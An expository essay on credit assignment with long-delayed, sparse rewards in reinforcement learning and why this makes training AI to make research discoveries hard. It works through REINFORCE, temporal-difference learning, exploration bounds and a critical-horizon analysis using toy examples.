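# Long-delayed rewards in research and the difficulty of training AI to make discoveries

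## What credit assignment is, and why research is a hard case of it

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier steps caused a later result, and how much each contributed. In the 1960s, the microbiologist Thomas Brock collected bacteria from the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park to learn how anything could live there, and the work had no visible use. About twenty years later, biochemists used a heat-resistant enzyme from one of those bacteria, *Thermus aquaticus*, to make copying DNA in a test tube routine and automatic.

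The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to raise that score. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) points out that most decision problems take a long time to finish and give little feedback along the way, and that the feedback that does come may be "weak, noisy, or deceiving". Research often has all of these features at once.

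### A field trip in three steps

Suppose a program plans small field trips. It first chooses whether to sample a hot spring or a pond, then whether to store the sample in glass or plastic, then whether to label it in ink or pencil. At the end, a laboratory tests the sample for an enzyme that survives great heat. Suppose also that the enzyme is found in every hot spring and no pond, and that the bottle and label make no difference. Pignatelli and colleagues use a similar example, in which the program has two options at every step but the first choice alone determines the outcome.

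The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In current systems it is usually a neural network, but this example needs only three adjustable numbers, one for each choice, which at the start give every option a probability of ½. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt, from the first step to the final result (for example, hot spring, glass, ink, enzyme found). The *horizon* is the number of steps between the start of an attempt and its reward, here three. The *reward* is the score, which is 0 after each of the first two steps and 1 or 0 after the third, depending on the test. Such a reward is *sparse*, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere and typically given only for final success.

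The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given point to the end of the trajectory. The field trips need no discount, but many methods discount the return by multiplying each reward by a factor below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is multiplied by about 0.00004, so a discount that hardly matters in a short game nearly eliminates the reward at the end of a long project.

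The *value function* estimates the reward still to be expected from a given situation. Under the starting policy, the value is ½ before the trip begins. It becomes 1 once the program has sampled a hot spring, or 0 once it has sampled a pond, and the bottle and the label do not change it. An action's *advantage* is the return the program can expect after the action minus the value of the situation in which it acts. The hot spring has an advantage of +½, the pond has −½, and every other action has 0.

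Those numbers correctly assign credit in this toy example, but a program can perform perfectly without them. If it always goes to a hot spring and always uses glass, it collects the full reward every time, and nothing in its record shows that the glass has no effect. Pignatelli and colleagues conclude more generally that finding an optimal policy is easier than knowing which of its actions were necessary.

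### One multiplier for every step

Policy-gradient methods make the actions of well-rewarded trajectories more likely and those of badly rewarded ones less likely. The basic version follows from a few lines of algebra. Write P(τ) for the probability of a trajectory τ under the current policy and R(τ) for its return. The quantity to raise is the average return,

J = Σ P(τ) R(τ),

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories. Its gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change to the policy's adjustable numbers raises J fastest, is Σ ∇P(τ) R(τ). Enumerating all trajectories is hopeless for any real task, but the identity ∇P = P ∇log P turns the sum into an average:

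∇J = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ) = average of R(τ) ∇log P(τ).

A program can estimate an average from a sample of attempts. P(τ) is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the world's probability for each situation that follows. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the world's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the policy's numbers. This leaves the sum over steps of ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ), where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ. The program can therefore estimate the gradient without a model of how hot springs work.

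One refinement is left. The probabilities of all trajectories add up to 1 whatever the policy, so the average of ∇log P(τ) is zero, and subtracting a fixed number b, the *baseline*, from every return leaves the average gradient unchanged. The estimate from a single trajectory is then

(R − b) × Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ).

This is the REINFORCE estimator, which Williams described in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992) for networks of randomly firing units. In his version for attempts with one reward at the end, each weight has an accumulator that sums its gradient terms during the attempt. When the reward arrives, each weight changes by its total multiplied by R − b and a learning rate. Williams proved that the average update is proportional to the true gradient if all weights share one learning rate and the baseline b does not depend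 on the actions in the attempt.

When the only reward comes at the end, the factor R − b is outside the sum over steps, so the step that made the discovery gets the same multiplier as a routine step such as labelling a bottle.

In the field-trip example, suppose each choice has one adjustable number that sets the probability p of picking the first option through the logistic function. The gradient term for that choice is 1 − p if the program picks the first option and −p if it picks the other. At the start p is ½, so the term is +½ or −½. If b is ½, the average return, and the program goes to a hot spring, uses glass and ink, and succeeds, all three numbers move by ½ × ½ = +¼ of the learning rate. The update therefore favours glass and ink exactly as strongly as hot springs.

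The error cancels when the updates are averaged over the eight equally likely trajectories. The number for the site moves by +¼ every time, since a failed trip to a pond also pushes the policy towards hot springs. The number for the bottle moves by +¼ in four trajectories and −¼ in the other four, so its average change is zero. The estimator is therefore right on average, even though its update for the bottle is wrong in every attempt. The baseline helps to limit the size of these wrong updates. With b = 0 the average is the same, but the mean squared update for the bottle doubles.

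Williams found in simulations that REINFORCE was generally slow even when it succeeded. The version with one reward per attempt was especially slow, which he attributed to its "essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". When rewards arrive during the attempt, he described a better method that doesn't credit an action for rewards that came before it, because the action cannot have caused them. This doesn't help when the only reward comes at the very end, because every action comes before it and none can be ruled out.

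He also observed that the simplest two-action member of this family, which has no baseline, ends up choosing one action every time. On average it always moves towards the better action, but it can still settle on the worse one, just as a random walk that drifts to the right can still reach the left edge. If that happens, it never samples the better action again, which matters for any learner that is supposed to find new things.

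### Letting each prediction correct the last

Pignatelli and colleagues trace the problem back to Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". Minsky imagined a game of chess that involves a million decisions and asked whether we could give each one a millionth of the credit. He thought this works only where the decisions are nearly independent, and that a system built that way can solve only weak problems. As a cautionary example, he cited Friedberg's program for writing 64-instruction programs, which reinforced individual instructions that had appeared in successful ones. It took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky thought the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do something together. He wanted learning systems to reward subgoals, and their designers to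 order problems from easy to hard.

Richard Sutton's doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), addressed the part of the problem that concerns time. (Structural credit assignment is the related problem of determining which component of a network deserves the credit.) His *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) presented the classical method for handling delay. Temporal-difference learning uses the gap between one prediction and the next, whereas conventional methods use the gap between a prediction and the final outcome. A forecaster who on Thursday expects a dry Saturday, and on Friday sees clouds coming in, can correct Thursday's reasoning on Friday without waiting to see whether it rains.

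In symbols, when the program moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r, it changes its value estimate V by

V(s) ← V(s) + α × (r + γV(s′) − V(s)),

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1 and γ is the discount factor. The expression in brackets is the *temporal-difference error*. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, decades earlier, had used a relative of the idea. It compared its evaluation of a position with the evaluation it reached by looking several moves ahead, and so it had something to learn from at every move of a game.

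Suppose that in the field-trip example all values start at zero, α and γ are both 1, and the program repeats the same successful trip. The first trip changes only the value of the situation just before the laboratory test, from 0 to 1. The second raises the value of having a hot-spring sample, and the third raises the value of the starting point. A project of 1,000 steps would need 1,000 repetitions for the reward to reach its starting point, although variants of the method carry part of each correction back more than one step at a time.

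Once the values are accurate, the program can replace R − b with each step's own temporal-difference error, which gives every step the correct multiplier. That error is 1 − ½ = +½ at the hot spring and 1 − 1 = 0 at the bottle and the label. Williams notes that pairing a policy with a learned critic of this kind was already a widely used approach to delayed rewards.

Everything then depends on the value function. Learning estimates from other estimates, or *bootstrapping*, reduces their variance but adds bias, as Pignatelli and colleagues explain, and they cite experiments in which the value estimates of deep networks diverged from the true values. A more basic obstacle in research is that the value of an intermediate result depends on what people do with it later. Pignatelli and colleagues give the example of a key, which is worth picking up only if the policy goes on to open the door. In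 1970, nobody had yet invented the DNA-copying method that needed the enzyme from *Thermus aquaticus*, so a value function trained on the whole history of microbiology up to that year would have had no example of this use in its training data.

Credit can also be assigned backwards, from the result. A measure that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, which the survey covers, compares how often the policy takes an action with how often that action appears in trajectories that reached a given return z. The credit is (1 − π(a | s) / P(a | s, z)) × z. For the successful field trips, z is 1. All of them began at a hot spring, compared with half of all trips, so the hot spring gets (1 − ½ ÷ 1) × 1 = ½. Half of them used glass, the same proportion as among all trips, so glass gets no credit. The answer is again correct, but the calculation needs enough successes to establish what they have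 in common, and a discovery that happens only once doesn't provide enough.

### Exploration, credit and evaluation

Learning from delayed rewards can fail in three places, and fixing one may not help the others. Tavakoli (2021), in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, distinguishes two of them: *exploration*, which discovers useful experiences, and *credit assignment*, which makes use of them. Both assume that a correct reward is available, but research also needs *evaluation*, which is the task of obtaining one.

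In an exploration failure, the program never reaches the reward. Suppose that only one site in a thousand has the enzyme, and that the test detects it at only one setting in a thousand. A program that chooses both at random succeeds, on average, once in a million attempts. Until it does, every return is 0 and a baseline that tracks the average return is also 0, so every update is exactly zero. Temporal-difference learning has the same problem, because a value function that is zero everywhere is consistent with everything the program has seen. The *pass rate*, the share of attempts that earn the reward, therefore limits how much the program can learn, however well it assigns credit.

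The bottle is an example of a credit failure, in which the reward arrives correctly and often enough, but the program cannot tell which steps earned it. The estimator solves this through repetition with variation, but each discovery happens only once in history. This may overstate the difficulty for a learner that understands what it is doing. Brock, for example, would not have needed a hundred field trips to rule out the ink. Minsky himself doubted that statistical averaging should be central to learning, because a more intelligent learner should more often get something definite from a single experience. His doubt is fair, and it applies more to REINFORCE than to learning in general. But such a learner needs a causal model to reason with, and Pignatelli and colleagues note that causal influence is much harder to learn from experience than the plain correlations behind most value functions.

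In an evaluation failure, the reward is late, disputed or wrong. Random errors do less harm than systematic ones. If the laboratory gets 20% of its tests wrong at random, the gap in average return between hot springs and ponds shrinks from 1 to 0.6, so learning is slower but still goes in the right direction. If the laboratory instead passes any sample with a neat ink label, the policy will drift towards neat labels. Williams's theorem will still hold, because it applies to whatever number is used as the reward. A late reward does harm that the formulas above don't show, because the horizon counts steps rather than calendar time. If the verdict on each trip took twenty years, the policy would get its first correction only after twenty years, however many trips ran in parallel.

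Credit for the discovery of Brock's bacteria would have been hard to assign for all three reasons. Few expeditions lead to anything comparable, the eventual success drew on the work of many other people, and for some twenty years there was no result to score. Credit is easier to assign in plenty of other research. For example, a chemist trying to increase the yield of a known reaction can measure it the same day.

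### Kinds of reward

Designers of learning systems have some choice about what to reward. An *outcome reward* is one score for the final result of a whole trajectory, like the laboratory test. A *process reward* scores the intermediate steps separately. For example, an experienced microbiologist might mark the choice of site, the bottle and the label. Process rewards make credit assignment much easier but evaluation harder, because a person or model has to evaluate each step before the final result is available.

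A *verifiable reward* is an outcome reward that a program can compute, for example by matching an answer, running a test or checking a proof. Computing it takes little time and compute, and leaves little room for dispute about whether an attempt met the stated criterion, though the criterion itself can be wrong. Williams reports that some of the more obvious reward functions for his network problems had severe "false maxima", points where every small change lowers the reward although a better solution exists elsewhere, and that REINFORCE often needed a carefully chosen reward function to succeed. A verifiable reward also doesn't help with exploration if no attempt passes the check.

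When the result that matters is too far off, a program can be trained on a *proxy reward*, an early, measurable signal used in place of the late result. For the field trips, the proxy could be the growth of a culture at 70 °C within a week of the program's return. This is a sensible measure because heat-loving bacteria are a good place to look for heat-resistant enzymes. But if the aim is to find new enzymes, a program trained on growth alone could earn the full reward by bringing back the same fast-growing bacterium from every trip.

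## A chain of choices with one reward at the end

The difficulty of exploration is easiest to calculate for a single chain of steps. A program has to take H steps in a row. At each step it chooses between several actions, and all but one of them end the attempt. The reward is 1 for reaching the end and 0 otherwise. A chemical purification has roughly this form if every stage has to work and the chemist can test only the final product.

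### The probability of a perfect attempt

Suppose the policy gives the right action the same probability p at every step. An attempt then succeeds with probability p^H. To find the gradient for one step, let q be the probability of the right action at that step and keep all the others at p. The average return is q × p^(H−1), so its derivative with respect to q is

p^(H−1).

With four equally likely actions, p is ¼. For H = 20, the program succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion attempts, and the gradient is (¼)^19, or about 4 × 10⁻¹². A computer running a million attempts per second would need about thirteen days, on average, for its first success. With ten more steps in the chain, the computer would need about 36,000 years.

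For the step in position i, the gradient is the product of p^(i−1), the chance of getting as far as that step, and p^(H−i), the chance of completing the rest of the chain afterwards. The program reaches the first step in every attempt, but the right action there almost never leads to a reward. At the last step the right action always earns the reward, but the program almost never gets there. The product is the same for every step. (A learning signal can also fade on its way back through a long system, but that is a separate problem.)

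Credit assignment is easy in this chain. REINFORCE gives every step of an attempt the same multiplier, which is correct here because a successful attempt contains only right actions, all of them necessary. Suppose each action has one adjustable number, the policy's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these numbers (a *softmax* policy), the learning rate is 1 and there is no baseline. The first success then raises p from 0.25 to about 0.48 at every step, which cuts the expected wait for the next success from 1.1 trillion attempts to about 2.9 million. After the second success, the wait is about 6,000 attempts, so nearly all the attempts needed for learning come before the first success.

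### What a better starting policy changes

The probability of success depends so strongly on p that a good starting policy can matter more than anything that happens in training. Pre-training on human text is one way to get such a policy.

| Probability of the right action at each step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.00003 |
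| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

If all 100 steps in a chain must be right, a policy that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds more than once in three. The first policy can still learn if attempts cost a fraction of a cent, but not if each one takes a month in a laboratory. A policy with a 10% error rate per step succeeds half the time on chains of about 7 steps, and one with a 1% error rate does so on chains of about 69.

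These figures apply only if every error is fatal, so they overstate the difficulty of many long tasks. Suppose the program detects 90% of its errors and can repeat the step when it does. A policy with p = 0.9 then completes each step with probability 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.989, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.00003 to about 0.33. Having more than one right action also helps. If two of the four actions are right at every step, a random policy completes 20 steps about once in a million attempts instead of once in a trillion. The chain is therefore a good model of research only where mistakes stay hidden until the end and few routes lead to the result.

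### When the exact gradient is too small

More attempts give a better estimate of the gradient, but in this chain the true gradient is itself close to zero. Suppose that H = 20, the program can compute the gradient exactly, it adjusts the probabilities directly, and the learning rate is 0.01. Raising p from 0.25 to 0.5 would take about 380 billion updates, and bringing it close to 1 would then take only about 1.5 million more. A graph of the program's success rate would look flat for more than 99.99% of the training.

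Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved a bound of this kind. Their chain has H + 2 states (situations), four actions, a reward only at the far end, and a discount factor of H/(H + 1). The adjustable numbers are again the probabilities. Their Proposition 4.1 assumes that all of these lie strictly between 0 and 1, and that the right action has a probability below ¼ in every state. The gradient of the return from the start of the chain then has a size of at most

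(1/3)^(H/4).

The same bound holds for higher derivatives up to order H/(40 log 2H) − 1, where log is the natural logarithm. This range includes the first derivative, the gradient, only when H is above about 560. For H = 600, the bound is (1/3)^150, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷². The policy at that point is still far from the best one. Its return is at least 75 lower, and no return can exceed 601.

A step of that size would do nothing on an ordinary computer. The standard 64-bit format stores a number near 0.25 to about 16 decimal places, so adding 10⁻⁷² leaves it unchanged. Some optimisation methods use second derivatives to escape flat regions, but for H = 2,000 the bound covers the first five derivatives. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the known guarantees for such methods do not directly carry over to this problem.

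The proposition requires p to be below ¼, so it does not apply to policies that already favour the right actions, such as a model whose pre-training has given it a good start on the task. For a policy without such a start, the requirement is mild, because whatever fixed probabilities a designer chooses in advance, the actions can be relabelled to give a version of the chain in which the right ones are unlikely.

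Starting some attempts partway along the chain would remove much of the difficulty. A random policy that starts one step from the end succeeds once in four attempts on average. Once it has learned that step, it can start two steps from the end, and so on back to the beginning. Agarwal and colleagues proved that if the starting states adequately cover the states an optimal policy visits, gradient ascent on the probabilities needs only a polynomial number of updates, meaning a number that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size. In research this would mean starting from a half-finished discovery, which is possible when reproducing a known result but rarely when looking for a new one.

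Some forms of the method can be very slow even with good starting states. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a chain-like problem with at most three actions per state, in which attempts start from all states equally often and the program knows the exact gradient. A softmax policy can still need a number of updates that grows faster than exponentially with the horizon. The program learns the right action for one state after another, and the number of updates each state takes is at least roughly the number for the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. Leaving constants aside, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. Li and colleagues designed this problem to be as bad as possible, so it is evidence about the worst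 case, not typical tasks.

The *natural policy gradient*, a different update rule, avoids both results as long as the gradients are exact. It rescales each update so that it no longer depends on how often the policy visits a state, which removes the factor p^(i−1) from the product above. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, regardless of the number of states, it comes within ε of the best return in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, where γ is the discount factor. For their chain with H = 600 and ε = 1, that is about 720,000 updates. But the rule requires the correct advantage of each action in states near the end of the chain, and a program that learns from its own attempts can estimate those advantages only by reaching those states.

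In *MADE*, Zhang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) ran exact policy gradients on the same chain and found that the plain version converged very slowly. Adding a term that keeps the policy's choices random helped, and adding one that spreads the policy's visits over more states appeared to work best.

### Rewarding unvisited states

Agarwal and colleagues note that two algorithms, E³ and R-MAX, need only a polynomial number of samples to solve the chain. Their proposition is therefore a limit only on methods that follow the gradient of the reward.

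*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) presented E³, short for "explicit explore or exploit". The program records where each action leads and uses these records to model its environment. It explores as long as it can find an efficient way to learn more, then computes and follows the best policy for its model. Kearns and Singh proved that the number of actions and the computing time are polynomial in the number of states and the horizon.

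Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, replaced the explicit decision with an optimistic assumption. The algorithm works as follows:

1. At the start, the program's model assigns the highest possible reward to every action in every state.
2. The program computes the best policy for this model and follows it.
3. It records the reward and the next state after each action.
4. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it marks the pair as known and replaces the optimistic guess with the observed frequencies. It then computes a new policy.

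The best policy for such a model tends to lead to unknown actions, because the model predicts the most reward from them. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that over a suitable number of steps, the program either earns close to the best achievable reward or has a good chance of collecting new data on an unknown action. The number of unknown actions is limited, so the program cannot explore forever.

In the 20-step chain with four actions, each action at a given step always has the same effect, so one trial of each is enough. Every failed attempt identifies one wrong action, which the program then avoids. There are 3 × 20 = 60 wrong actions, so the program succeeds by its 61st attempt at the latest, while random choice takes 1.1 trillion attempts on average. The program is faster because it learns from failed attempts: one that ends at step 7 with no reward adds an entry to R-MAX's map, but produces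 no update in REINFORCE without a baseline.

A polynomial bound can still be large. When actions have random effects, the proof for R-MAX requires about (4NT/ε)³ trials of each action in each state. Here N is the number of states, T is roughly the horizon, ε is the tolerated error in the average reward per step, and the highest reward is 1. With N and T both at 20 and ε at 0.001, this comes to about 4 × 10¹⁸ trials, far more than random search needs in the simple chain. With N and T at 100, it is about 6 × 10²², whereas random search would need about 10⁶⁰ attempts. The bound is a worst case, and it matters because it grows much more slowly than the number of attempts random search needs.

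### A combination lock with misleading rewards

In *PC-PG*, Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) tested whether a policy-gradient method could gain the same ability. In their test problem, the program's first action takes it into one of two combination locks, each a chain of length H. At every position, nine of the ten actions lead to a dead state it cannot recover from. Reaching the end of one lock gives a reward of 5 and the other a reward of 2, and nothing at the start indicates which is which.

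Early training favours the dead state because each correct step gives a reward of −1/H, while entering the dead state gives 0. A program that opens the better lock loses 1 in total along the way and then receives 5, but one that enters the dead state immediately scores higher than one that gets only halfway. For H = 5, a random policy that gets the first position right loses 0.2 and then has about one chance in 10,000 of reaching a reward of at most 5, an average gain of about 0.0005.

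The experiment ran each of three methods 20 times. The first was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient method. The second was PPO with random network distillation (RND), which adds an exploration bonus that is larger in unfamiliar states and is known from its use in video games. The third was the new method, PC-PG (policy cover–policy gradient).

| Method | H = 2 | H = 5 | H = 10 | H = 15 |
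|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with RND | 75% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| PC-PG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Agarwal and colleagues attribute PPO's failures to the misleading rewards. The experiment cannot separate their effect from the rarity of reaching the end, because at H = 5 a random policy would get there only about once in 100,000 attempts even if the steps carried no penalty. With the RND bonus, success no longer fell steadily as the locks got longer (the difference between 40% and 55% is three runs out of 20). But the program explored one lock to its end, its policy became nearly deterministic, and it never went back to the other lock, so it missed the larger reward in about half the runs.

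PC-PG prevents this by storing earlier policies as a *policy cover*. In each round it runs the stored policies to get partway along the chain, then trains a new policy from there. It also adds a bonus for actions that the stored policies have rarely taken, including any action in an unvisited state. In a problem with a small number of states, this bonus depends on how often the program has taken each action in each state, and PC-PG has a polynomial guarantee like those of E³ and R-MAX. It is still a policy-gradient method, but it follows the gradient of the original reward plus the bonus.

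The result is strong for a problem of this kind, but it helped a lot that the program always had an exact description of where it was. Its input was a vector that encoded which lock it was in, its position and the time step, and the bonus used the same vector.

### When the states cannot be listed

E³ and R-MAX depend on such a description. Kearns and Singh say that their result requires the program to observe its state and does not cover problems with too many states to treat one by one. Brafman and Tennenholtz also assume that the program always recognises the state it has reached, and their bound grows with the number of states in an explicit list. In a research project, the state includes everything the researchers have measured, built and read so far, and no two projects are ever in exactly the same state. Every state's visit count is then 0 or 1, and every new state earns the same bonus.

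The chain has few states because every wrong action has the same recognisable result. If each wrong action instead opened a new line of work that looked as promising as the right one, twenty choices among four actions would produce a tree with about 1.5 trillion states. An algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states would then be exponential in the number of steps, and R-MAX would have no advantage over trying every path. A wrong turn in research is often like this, since a project built on a false assumption can produce publishable results for years.

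No general method could search such a tree quickly if its branches had nothing in common. Real problems have regularities, and algorithms for large state spaces are designed to use them by treating similar states alike. Langford and co-authors developed metric-E³, whose running time does not directly depend on the number of states. It requires a natural measure of distance between states and enough local similarity to build accurate models. The algorithm in Henaff (2019), *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces*, uses disagreement between models instead of counts. It keeps several models that fit the data so far and looks for policies on which their predictions differ, much as a scientist might choose an experiment to distinguish between two theories. Its guarantee assumes perfect planning and a correct model among the candidates. The second assumption is hard to defend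 in basic research, where the right theory may be one nobody has proposed.

Practical versions use a neural network to estimate how familiar a state is. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, note that such estimates become inefficient and noisy when states are continuous and have many dimensions. They add that bonuses can interfere with credit assignment. If a program learns from the sum of the real reward and a bonus, a badly scaled bonus can outweigh the real reward, and the program may not register that it has completed the task. Their method trains separate exploratory policies on bonuses and updates the main policy using the real rewards these policies find. It outperformed the alternatives they tested on discrete and continuous tasks with sparse rewards, although its update is a biased estimate of the true gradient.

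Someone still has to decide what counts as a new state. A program that treated every pool in Yellowstone as a separate state would earn a bonus at each one, even if they all contained the same bacteria. If it treated them all as a single state, "hot spring", it would earn almost nothing after the first few visits and might miss the pool with the useful enzyme. The right grouping depends on which differences between pools matter to the organisms in them, which was part of what Brock was trying to find out in the 1960s.

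## A production line inspected only at its end

In the 20-step chain, the hard part was reaching the first success, which showed that every step had been right. In many other tasks, attempts succeed fairly often, and the hard part is working out which steps determined the outcome.

Suppose that half of all attempts at a task succeed, and that one extra step raises the success rate to 52%. An experimenter who wants to detect this difference has to compare attempts with the step and attempts without it. Each group needs about

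(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.52 × 0.48) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,800 attempts.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The products in the second bracket are the variances of a single result in each group. A program that plays a fast video game can make 19,600 attempts quickly. If each attempt is a three-month research project, one team would need 4,900 years, and a thousand teams would need almost five years.

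The experimenter can vary many steps at random in the same attempts, so testing a hundred steps does not take a hundred times as many attempts. The size of the effect matters much more than the number of steps. Detecting an effect of one percentage point takes four times as many attempts as detecting an effect of two, while detecting an increase in success from 50% to 70% takes only about 90 attempts per group. The number of attempts needed to assign credit to an early step therefore depends on how much of its effect is left at the end.

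### How the effect of a step fades

*The Critical Horizon*, a preprint by Emadi (2026), analyses a production line whose products go through H stages and get one pass-or-fail test at the end. In a semiconductor factory, sensors record temperatures, pressures and vibrations at every stage, but credit depends on coarser information, such as the wafer's grade (within specification, marginal or defective). Emadi calls this coarser information the *abstract state*. Many sensor patterns correspond to one grade, just as many sentences can express the same step of an argument. Emadi assumes that the probabilities of the next grade depend only on the current one.

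The simplest version has two grades, good and bad, and each stage switches a wafer from one to the other with probability p. Polishing, for example, may repair a bad wafer or scratch a good one. If a share g of the wafers is good before a stage, the share afterwards is

g(1 − p) + (1 − g)p = p + (1 − 2p)g.

The stage therefore multiplies any difference in g by 1 − 2p, which is 0.92 if p is 4%. An early step that raises the share of good wafers from 50% to 61% makes a difference of about 2 percentage points twenty stages later. To detect the step's effect, an inspector needs about 320 wafers per group if they are checked right after the step, but about 9,100 if they are checked after the twenty stages.

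Because the number of wafers depends on the square of the difference, the signal shrinks at each stage by a factor of (1 − 2p)², here about 0.85. This is the *contraction rate* η. For any number of grades, Emadi measures the signal by the χ²-divergence

Σ (P(z) − Q(z))² / Q(z),

where P(z) and Q(z) are the probabilities of grade z after a correct and a faulty version of the step. The rate η is then an upper limit on the fraction of this divergence that survives one stage. If the divergence just after step t is Δ², at most η^(H−t) × Δ² reaches the final test.

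The signal fades because later stages repair some bad wafers and spoil some good ones, so the early step matters less to the result. If no later stage can undo or imitate a step's effect, η is 1 and the signal does not fade. On the imaginary field trips, for example, no choice of bottle or label could turn a pond sample into a hot-spring sample, so the laboratory test at the end was as informative about the site as a test done there. A faded signal can still be worth recovering, because fifty small effects may add up to a large one.

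### How far back a final test can reach

Emadi proves that a test of step t needs at least (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t)Δ²) final results, where ε is the sum of its two error probabilities. Leaving out (1 − ε)², which changes little, n results can be enough only if nΔ²η^(H−t) is at least 1. Taking logarithms gives

H − t ≤ ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η).

The right-hand side is the *critical horizon*, the largest distance from the end at which we can still tell a good step from a bad one from a final test. Emadi's main example is a semiconductor line with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers and Δ² = 0.2. In the two-grade line, this Δ² corresponds to a step that raises the share of good wafers from 50% to about 72%.

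| Contraction rate η | Critical horizon with 10,000 wafers | Stages added by doubling the wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 21 | 1.9 |
| 0.85 | 47 | 4.3 |
| 0.90 | 72 | 6.6 |

At η = 0.85, the final test reaches back 47 stages, so it cannot assess the earliest of the 50. Another 10,000 wafers would extend its reach by only about four stages, and doubling the reach to 94 would take 20 million wafers. With 100 comparable research projects instead of wafers, and the same Δ² and η, the reach would be about 18 steps.

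Emadi concludes that at η = 0.90 the final test is enough for the whole line. But the formula gives only a necessary condition, and at the horizon the signal is no larger than the noise. The standard of 5% and 80% used above requires nΔ²η^(H−t) to be about 8, even if the inspector already knows the normal pass rate. That reduces the reach to about 34 stages at η = 0.85 and 53 at η = 0.90, so Emadi's conclusion still holds, but narrowly.

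Emadi also simulated artificial chains of 40 steps with η = 0.7, drawing 1,000 results under each of two hypotheses about a step. A simple classifier identified the right hypothesis 89% of the time for a step next to the end, but did no better than chance for steps about 23 or more from the end, close to the formula's limit of 26. Emadi built the chains to have the assumed contraction rate, so this agreement confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real factories or language models.

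Emadi also applies the theory to language models that reason in many steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues found in 2024 that value functions trained on final answers gave almost the same prediction for all early steps of a solution. In Emadi's model, the data allow little better than a constant prediction for those steps. Emadi's example is a solution that can be on track, contain a minor error or contain a fatal one. With invented probabilities for moving between these states, η is at most 0.7, and a million samples with Δ² = 0.1 are enough to trace the final result back about 32 steps. Emadi did not measure η for any language model, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

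### Repeating attempts from the same point

An obvious remedy is to run the later steps many times from the same intermediate point and average the results. If each of W results has variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance

(σ²/W) × (1 + (W − 1)ρ).

The W attempts are therefore equivalent to W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that approaches 1/ρ as W grows. At ρ = 0.2, ten attempts are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and 500 are equivalent to 5.0. A fivefold gain in sample size adds only about ten stages to the horizon at η = 0.85.

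Emadi tested this formula with a language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Answers to the same problem had a correlation of about 0.49, and 16 answers gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. But if the model and the problem are both fixed, separately sampled answers are independent, so a thousand of them measure the model's pass rate on that problem as well as a thousand tosses measure a coin's bias. The correlation probably comes from pooling problems of different difficulty, since a right answer suggests that the problem is easy and that other answers to it will tend to be right too. If so, the limit of 1/ρ applies to estimates of average performance across problems, and is not an objection to comparing many sampled answers to one problem.

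The limit is more relevant to a funder who wants to know whether a research method works in general. With ρ = 0.2, 500 projects that share five starting points provide about as much information as 24 independent ones, because a flaw in a starting point affects every project built on it.

### Where to place checkpoints

An inspection partway along the line helps much more than extra wafers. If the inspector checks the grade at stage u, the signal from step t weakens over only u − t stages. When every stage has the same η, the step with the longest wait for its next inspection is the hardest to assess, so the best schedule spaces the inspections evenly. With m inspections, the longest wait is H/(m + 1) stages, rounded up.

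In the 50-stage line with η = 0.85, assessing the earliest steps from the final test alone takes at least about 16,900 wafers. One inspection at stage 25 lowers this minimum to about 290. In Emadi's example, the final test costs $10 per wafer and the inspection adds $50. Testing each wafer then costs six times as much, but the minimum total testing cost falls from about $169,000 to about $17,000.

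When the signal fades faster at some stages than others, inspections should go where it fades fastest. Each stage adds ln(1/η) to a total whose limit depends on n and Δ², and the best schedule places each inspection as late as that limit allows. In Emadi's example, a customer has 50 contacts with a company. The signal fades quickly over the early contacts (η = 0.6) and slowly over the rest (η = 0.95), so the single inspection comes after contact 16 instead of at the midpoint. For the number of samples to grow only polynomially with the length of the process, the number of inspections must grow almost in proportion to that length.

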